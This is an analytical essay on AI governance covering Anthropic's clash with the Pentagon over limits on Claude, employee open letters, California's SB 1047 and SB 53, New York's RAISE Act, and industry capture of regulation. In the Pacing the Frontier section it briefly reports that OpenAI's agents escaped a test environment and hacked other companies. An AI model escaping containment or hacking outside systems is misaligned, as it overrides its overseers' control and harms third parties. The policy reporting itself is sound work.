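At a meeting on 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called these concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could force it to supply Claude without limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused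 on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

The Pentagon argued on principle that officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight wars, within the law. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, was the only group to file a brief on the government's side in the appeals court in Washington. In a statement, it conceded that a company may decline the government's business, but objected to one that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". As an example of what worried officials, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said Anthropic had told them in December that they would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. Having to make that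 call would be a serious problem for a commander in the middle of an operation. That is a reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but a much weaker reason to treat the company as a saboteur.

Michael also made a technical argument in a four-page memorandum that became the basis for the designation. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in an operation abroad. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The company submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

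The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation, the contractor ban and Trump's order. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a security risk, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

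Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, from 2018, and on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so as to deny its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company had said it had no remote off switch, but the judges replied that it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. They also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

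Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" in this law implied deception, and that Anthropic had not deceived anyone because it had stated its limits openly. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

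The refusal was a very costly signal. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The refusal did not make the Pentagon accept the two limits, but Anthropic kept some leverage because its models were so capable. Hegseth gave the military up to six months to stop using Claude. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April.

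### Employees at the other companies

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected. Employees of Google and OpenAI had tried to prevent this. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes their letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked the heads of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands together. A joint refusal matters because one company's refusal has little effect on the Pentagon if a competitor will do the work.

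The Decoder initially counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and by 10 March there were nearly 900. More than 100 Google AI employees also asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for the same limits Anthropic had set. Dean and more than 30 other employees of the two companies then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities. They argued that punishing Anthropic would damage the whole American AI industry. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its deal.

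None of this changed what OpenAI or Google did. The brief may have helped Anthropic in court, but Lin relied mainly on the government's own statements and emails. The staff were also in a weaker position than the Maven protesters, because their companies could now see the consequences of refusing the Pentagon.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The same problem of competition led employees to turn to the government. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, staff from several AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* warned that the companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control. It said that society might need more time, but that no company or country wanted to slow down alone and nobody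 had the means to slow everyone together. The signatories therefore asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governmental tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter asked for the means to "pace" AI development, or control its speed, in the future. It did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some of them did want to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", while a colleague who signed was against stopping. They could all sign because they only had to agree that the option might be needed.

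The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The total soon passed 1,200 and was over 1,300 by September. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a count by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, who compared each company's signatures on the site with the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

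| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,300 |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date and include lawyers and sales staff as well as researchers. Support was much stronger among company leaders. Amodei signed, as did Anthropic's chief science officer and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and the smaller company Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

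Because the companies backed the letter, its signature count is weaker evidence of what staff expect than it appears. An OpenAI engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with the employer, and about half of the signatures in Trask's count came from Anthropic, which recruits people who worry about AI. The signatures from Meta may be stronger evidence, because on the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The 267 people who signed anonymously may also have thought that signing carried some risk. The letter made a specific claim about automated research, which staff see at work, so it is still better evidence of what they expect than the 2023 statement on extinction.

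### Objections to the letter

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected several objections, including one from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." This applies to Amodei much more than to a junior engineer, who can only stop working. The signatories had already replied in the letter that competition punishes whoever slows first. A pause at one company would leave the others free to continue, and the companies want a neutral body to verify that everyone has slowed down.

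But companies can act alone to some extent, and OpenAI had already done so. Altman said the hacking incident had forced it to pause training. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents, according to Fortune (2026), though both were reportedly also working on more powerful models. A company that pauses alone can't set the pace of the whole industry, but it can reduce the danger from its own models. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, accepted part of Sinofsky's point. In a comment on the letter, he said he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

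Other critics saw the letter as an attempt by the leading companies to keep out smaller competitors. The letter proposes no licence or fee that would burden a start-up, and a limit on the most advanced research would first affect the companies whose staff signed. The worry is still reasonable, because a limit on everyone could preserve the lead of the companies that were ahead when it began. That would depend on the rules, which nobody had written.

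Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the letter far too mild. The letter opens by saying that a good outcome from AI "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that a bridge with such odds of collapse would close at once. He also objected to the phrase "security measures", because he thought such measures would be useless against a machine that could improve itself. He wanted the letter to say that society might need the option to stop before automated research got out of control. He was still glad the letter existed and called it progress.

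Mowshowitz agreed with Soares about the danger and strongly preferred Soares's version of that clause, but defended the milder text. He argued that many signatories would have dropped out if it had said "stop", and that the vague wording let people sign without sharing one view of the risk. He added that security measures might be necessary even if they were not enough. This is a good defence of the letter as a way of gathering names. But officials who read it could not tell how worried the signatories were, which is what they most needed to learn from insiders.

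The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The letter had already called for an international effort, and some experts suggest a deal like those on nuclear arms, in which each side accepts limits and can check that the other complies. Checking software is much harder than counting missile silos, but researchers at Soares's institute report that they can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the developer discloses enough information. This might let an inspector confirm what a company says it ran. Nobody knows whether China would agree to such inspections. Catalini's question is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but it gives little reason not to find out whether a joint slowdown is possible.

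### What Washington did

By the day after the letter came out, Altman had already talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. The administration had spent the previous two months restricting the release of some frontier models, so its interest in controlling them can't have begun with the letter. An international effort was a harder request, because the administration had argued that global rules would hold the United States back against China. The administration came closest in November, when Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with China, but after a summer of incidents the letter was only one of several possible reasons.

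In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu linked the letter to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch", but no law followed that autumn. Amodei and Altman both called publicly for a slower pace in September, and agreed to give independent evaluators continuing access to their companies, much like an employee's. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this progress but asked whether oversight should depend on voluntary commitments (Carson 2026, *The people building the most powerful AI*). He urged Congress to make companies report incidents during training and testing, a kind of rule his group campaigns for. In November the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress was still asking the next Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

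One reader of Mowshowitz's post had predicted that the letter would fail because employees have more power over managers than over governments, and compared it with physicists' letters against nuclear weapons. In July 1945 seventy Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went through military channels and apparently never reached him. The staff who signed in 2026 had much better access, since their chief executives could speak to the White House directly. Another reader, who sometimes advises policymakers, thought such letters useful because they give officials political cover to act. An official could cite the 1,300 employees to justify a slowdown, but the letter doesn't specify when to begin one.

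## The fight over two California AI bills

AI company employees and outside campaigners argued over two California bills on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The author, the governor and most of the interested groups were the same both times, so it is easier than usual to see what changed the result.

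### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. A developer would have had to do the following:

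1. Before training, protect the model from theft, be able to shut down every copy under its own control, and publish a safety protocol with trade secrets removed.
2. Before release, test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and add safeguards. The bill banned the release of any model that still posed an unreasonable risk.
3. Every year from 2026, hire an outside auditor and have a senior executive sign a statement of compliance.
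4. After a safety incident, report it to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or threatened public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the thresholds.

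The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", but not to guarantee that a model was harmless. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a commentary arguing that AI developers already owed this duty under ordinary negligence law, so the bill mostly spelled out what the duty meant.

### The supporters and the opponents

Three outside groups sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, and the youth group Encode Justice cared mainly about AI's dangers. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted the state to build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, somebody made a deal to combine the two sets of goals.

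Senior scientists joined them in August 2024. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it, although its first letter was mostly about AI copying its members' voices. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk backed the bill late that month, calling the decision a "tough call". His support was useful because opponents had been presenting the bill as an attack on technological progress, and his own company, xAI, was building large models.

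Insiders contributed facts as well as opinions. After OpenAI announced its opposition to SB 1047, two former employees replied in an open letter, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They wrote that an early version of GPT-4 had been released in India in breach of OpenAI's safety procedures. Kokotajlo told The Markup, for its article *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, that Microsoft had given the model to a few thousand users there in 2022 without approval, and that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led someone to report it promptly. The two men also pointed out that OpenAI had already voluntarily committed to most of what the bill required.

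In September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Because the signatories came from companies that ran such tests, their statement directly answered the complaint that the science was too immature for legislation.

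Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. So did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, several business associations, more than 130 start-up founders who signed a letter with the incubator Y Combinator, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom against it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued a statement opposing it.

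Hardly any start-up spends $100 million on training a model, but the founders worried about start-ups because many build their products on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing such models if they had to answer for what other people did with them. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared this to making an engine designer responsible for every car later built around the engine.

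The comparison is exaggerated, because the bill covered only harms to which the developer's model had materially contributed. Li's warning that the shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI was wrong, because the rule applied only to copies the developer controlled. But developers had to take reasonable care over modified copies as well as their own. A company that publishes a model can't foresee every modification or recall the copies, so the objection to this duty was serious, and the bill's supporters never fully answered it.

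Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight members of Congress, argued instead that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem without agreed standards or tests, and that there was "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They wanted the state to defer to Congress and focus on existing misuse, such as scams. They did like the bill's provisions for CalCompute, whistleblower protections and public reporting requirements.

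### How Anthropic's position moved

Anthropic first said it would support SB 1047 only if Wiener amended it. It objected most strongly to a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and to the state's power to punish companies before any harm occurred. In August 2024 legislators removed the division and narrowed that power. Wiener had already told start-up founders he was open to dropping the division, so Anthropic was not the only influence, but this is one of the clearer cases of an AI company changing the text of a bill.

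Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It considered the new version halfway between the original and its own proposal. It still worried about vague auditing rules, court orders issued before any harm occurred, and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse. Supporters often overstated the letter by counting it as an endorsement. Newsom could infer from it that the most safety-minded of the leading companies thought the decision was close.

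### The veto

Newsom's reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mostly matched the opponents' arguments, but he agreed with the bill's supporters on two important points.

| Newsom's position | Who had already argued something similar | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, and small models may be as dangerous as large ones | California Chamber of Commerce | Opponents |
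| Rules should consider whether a system works in a high-risk setting | California Chamber of Commerce, which objected to regulating the technology itself | Opponents |
| Rules must rest on evidence about what AI systems can do | Lofgren and Eshoo | Opponents |
| The state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting | Bengio and colleagues | Supporters |
| California may have to act without Congress | Anthropic | Supporters |

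The message did not mention open-source models or legal liability, which had been the technology companies' loudest complaints. It did not mention the employees either.

Supporters thought the first reason was insincere. Astral Codex Ten asserted that nobody actually wanted to reject the bill for failing to regulate small models. The California Chamber of Commerce had in fact made this complaint five weeks earlier, though it seems unlikely that the Chamber wanted a law covering more of its members. The second reason does not address the danger that worried the sponsors. If a terrorist modifies a general-purpose model to design a weapon, a rule about high-risk uses would not stop him, but a duty on the original developer might.

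Newsom's doubts predated the letters of August 2024. In May he warned an audience that the state could put itself "in a perilous position" by overregulating AI. Several investors who opposed the bill were also his political allies or donors, which a veto message would be unlikely to mention. The letters may have supplied the wording for a decision he was already inclined to make.

### The expert group

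On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would ask experts to help California find a better approach. Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the resulting working group. Chayes ran the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley, and Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court, headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Supporters of SB 1047 were suspicious of Li because she had opposed the bill and had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz.

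The group's report, published in June 2025, was friendlier to regulation than they had feared. It did not endorse any bill, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes its main recommendations:

- Companies should disclose the risks they find in their models and what they do about them. The report cited the tobacco industry, which hid its own research on cancer.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to.
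- Whistleblower protection should extend to dangers that break no law.
- Independent experts should assess models too, because developers can't fully understand the risks on their own.
- Computing power can serve as a first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but legislators should be able to change the measure. The report warned against using the size of the company instead.

Li's opposition to SB 1047 probably made the report more useful to Wiener, because opponents who had quoted her in 2024 could hardly dismiss her conclusions a year later as alarmist.

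### What SB 53 kept, dropped and added

Wiener began SB 53 with the least disputed parts of the old bill. When the Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, it covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, both of which Lofgren and Eshoo had said they would support. The rules on transparency and incidents were in the bill by 8 July, three weeks after the report. That timing suggests the report prompted their return, although the idea of a published safety protocol came from SB 1047.

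The Assembly committee then strengthened the bill by adding annual outside audits from 2030, arguing that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. To spare smaller companies, it limited the bill to developers with revenue above $100 million, a figure that Anthropic had recently suggested. On 5 September legislators reversed much of this. The California Legislature (2025) lists thirteen changes, including removing the audits and cutting the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

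| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The company chooses its own standards, publishes them and must follow them |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release | No ban, but the company must publish its risk assessment |
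| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Who keeps the thresholds up to date | A state agency and the new board | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

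SB 53 also added a requirement that the largest developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This requirement matters more as companies use their best models internally before selling them. The bill kept CalCompute and a narrower form of whistleblower protection.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which Cuéllar leads, describes SB 53 as a lighter, more flexible framework whose details companies can fill in as best practices develop. That flexibility also lets a company comply by writing a weak plan and following it faithfully. Unlike voluntary promises, the law does stop a company from quietly abandoning its plan, but without audits the state depends largely on the company's own account and on whistleblowers.

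Anthropic moved furthest, endorsing SB 53 and praising it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" SB 1047. The company had described SB 1047 less harshly at the time, calling its required safety protocols flexible policies. The California Chamber of Commerce said in 2024 that no amount of fine-tuning could fix SB 1047. By September 2025 it opposed SB 53 only "unless amended", and thanked Wiener for his changes. The Chamber and two other trade groups still complained that SB 53 ignored dangerous models from small companies, a complaint they could support by quoting the expert report.

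### New York's version

New York is a third case. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also required safety protocols from the largest developers. According to the Assembly committee's comparison, the bill was stricter than SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The agreement kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

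### What made the difference

Neither insider support nor legislative majorities can explain why California's SB 1047 failed and SB 53 succeeded, because each bill had both. The employees' campaign was more prominent for SB 1047. That bill passed its final votes by 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, and the Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7.

The best explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 is that it demanded less of the companies it covered. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 used the same computing threshold and exempted smaller companies from its main duties. He signed it anyway, so that objection can't have been decisive. Hochul's rewriting of New York's RAISE Act supports this explanation, since New York had no expert group of its own and she also settled for published plans and small fines.

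The expert report had a more limited influence. Newsom had asked for evidence, and a year later he could say he had it. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the report a "roadmap". But the final law departs from the report on independent assessment, where the companies had most to lose. It also relies on company revenue, which the report had advised against. The report made it respectable for Newsom to sign a bill on frontier AI, and it probably brought the transparency rules back into SB 53, but it did not protect the parts the industry disliked.

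Company consent is hard to separate from the bill's content, since companies objected less because there was less to object to. Consent was also incomplete. Anthropic supported the bill, and no leading AI developer is on the list of opponents compiled by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). But the list includes large trade groups, and GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's biggest names spent millions on a last effort to stop the bill. Newsom therefore did not need every company to agree, though Anthropic's support made it easier for him to reject the claim that the law was unworkable.

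Federal policy had also changed. In 2024 opponents could argue that Washington was already acting, and the veto message mentioned work by the federal AI Safety Institute. That argument was much weaker by the time SB 53 reached Newsom, because Trump had revoked President Biden's main order on AI in January 2025. This may well have made Newsom keener to sign a bill. It doesn't explain why the bill was so mild, since Hochul asked for a weaker bill under the same federal conditions.

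### The attempt to override state laws

Republicans in Congress meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed that autumn. Trump then signed his December order against state AI laws, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would stand unless a court or Congress overrode them.

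There is a reasonable case for a single national law. Companies sell the same model in every state, and fifty sets of rules could conflict. Federal agencies also have much of the expertise on weapons and cyberattacks. Lofgren and Eshoo had made a version of this argument against SB 1047, although they were Democrats who had defended other California laws from federal override. California's legislators applied the same logic within the state in SB 53, which stops cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models.

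Many supporters of state laws also accept the principle. Anthropic told California legislators that it would rather have federal rules, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out in 2024 that Congress could always replace a state law later. SB 53 already allows for federal rules on reporting incidents, and in his signing message Newsom encouraged legislators to align the law with any later federal standards without lowering its own standards. The disagreement is mostly about whether states should have to give up their laws before Congress passes one.

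## How industry access turns into capture

Before Newsom signed SB 53, California legislators removed its outside audits and cut its maximum penalty by 90%. Those changes suited the AI companies, and critics of the industry call this kind of shift towards its interests "capture". Social scientists disagree about how much evidence the accusation needs.

### Stigler's theory and Carpenter's test

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products and fix prices. These favours are worth a lot to a few companies and cost each customer little, so the companies organise but customers mostly don't. In return, the companies provide politicians with votes and campaign money.

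Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. The limits were looser in states where farmers had more trucks. They were also looser where railways hauled freight over long distances, because those railways faced less competition from trucks.

On this theory, a leading AI company should want strict rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Critics thought they saw an example in May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. But the critics may have had interests of their own. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that companies sometimes accuse others of capture in ways that seem self-serving, and cite the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example.

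Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist (not the Charli Carpenter who studied campaigners), set a stricter test in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013). An accuser must first say what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. There must also be evidence that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. A rule that suits an industry does not by itself prove capture, because it may also suit the public, or officials may have chosen it for their own reasons. Carpenter also pointed out that an industry can capture policy by weakening rules, which he called corrosive capture, whereas Stigler had mostly described industries that gained from more rules.

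SB 53 is a plausible case of corrosive capture by Carpenter's test, but not a proven one. California's expert group had called for independent assessment of AI models, which is a reasonable statement of the public interest, and the September changes moved the bill away from that position. But the legislature withheld any correspondence with the companies, so outsiders cannot show that the companies caused the changes.

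### The channels that experts named

Wei and colleagues studied how AI companies try to influence American policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and foundations. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

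| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund and steer research | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts, or release only the flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for engineers and famous executives | 7 |
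| Media capture | Sponsor articles and host events with news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Submit more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of bodies that set standards | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought the idea made no sense when a single training run could cost billions of dollars. Carpenter's version of capture therefore fits the interviewees' fears better than Stigler's.

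The interviews record the opinions of a small group that Wei and colleagues did not choose at random, and they date from before any American state had passed a law on frontier AI. They also show how hard the first part of Carpenter's test is, because the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Nearly all of them wanted to prevent harm, but they disagreed about almost everything else.

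### Supplying information

Officials who don't understand a technology ask people who do, and in AI many of those people work for the companies. Wei and colleagues cite counts showing that industry employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023 and accounted for 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission officials registered that year. A former congressional staffer told them that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have the advantage. The staffer compared it to disputing military strategy with officers who know the statistics better and can always produce more.

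Written comments are the easiest part of this channel to measure. American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner warned in 2010 of "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies do respond to comments, and that businesses influence final rules more than other groups do. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

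Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for information capture in AI policy. They searched the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, and found 40 dockets (files on a proposed rule or a request for information) that dealt with AI and had led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments, and 2,664 remained after they dropped comments shorter than two pages, supplementary attachments and copies from mass campaigns.

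A language model then extracted every source that each comment cited, and the researchers checked its accuracy against comments they had marked up by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and the commenters into six types. Longer comments cite more, and some dockets attract more evidence than others, so the statistical model adjusted for comment length and for differences between dockets and organisations. The estimates below are for a comment of average length.

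| Commenter | Sources cited | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | Research articles, at about eight times the business rate |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | More of every kind of source than business |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | Government documents and research |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | Legal sources, at about three times the business rate |
| Businesses | 4.0 | Mostly websites |
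| Individuals | 2.5 | Few sources of any kind |

Companies' comments contained less evidence than those from any other type of organisation, so companies do not seem to be capturing agencies by flooding them with evidence. Tran and colleagues think that businesses instead rely on their status and experience, and act as advocates for a position. Companies also seem to write informally and leave the legal material to their trade associations. The businesses in the sample did not cite their own work reliably more often than others did. Just 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

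These results give little support to the idea that companies capture AI policy through comments alone, but they are weak evidence against capture by other routes. A company that can get a private meeting has less need to write a well-sourced letter. The information officials most want from an AI company is often unpublished, such as a model's safety test results, so an engineer who reports it has nothing to cite. The results also don't cover what the agencies did afterwards, since many of the dockets have not yet led to a rule.

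### Hiring officials

Companies that hire former officials get their knowledge and their contacts, and it is hard to tell which matters more. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen separated the two in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) by measuring how lobbyists' revenue changed when a US senator they had once worked for left office. The lobbyists lost a contact but knew as much about policy as before. Their revenue fell by about 24%, or some $182,000 a year, and did not recover in the following years, so clients had evidently been paying for access.

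The study estimates the monetary value of access but doesn't show that access changed any law. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann came closer to showing such an effect in their study of American patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The examiners may have been trying to please a future employer, although people also tend to apply to firms whose work they already admire.

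In AI, two of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues separately mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have spared it some requirements. Another pointed out that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had taken a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. Neither case meets Carpenter's standard, because France had its own reasons to protect a national champion and a second seat at a forum is a small favour.

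Banning such moves would make it harder for governments to get expert staff. In a brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, von Knebel explains that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more, and that borrowing staff from companies raises the same worry about divided loyalties. The Pentagon has drawn on people who moved in and out of government, including Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, and its rules on autonomous weapons would probably have been worse without them.

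### Paying for research and staff

Medicine has the best evidence on how funding affects research. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled studies that compared drug and medical device trials by funding source. Manufacturer-funded trials were about a third more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the product. The review did not find that these trials were generally less rigorous, so the bias probably came from choices such as which rival treatment to test against.

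AI companies fund research on AI safety too. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers, and Meta has paid university staff to design tests for language models. Academics who study the largest models may also need a company's computers. One of Wei's interviewees pointed out that a funder doesn't have to change anyone's mind, because it can support people who already agree with it. But unlike drug companies, AI companies don't rely on each study to get a product approved, so the medical figure is a reason to worry about bias in AI research but not an estimate of it.

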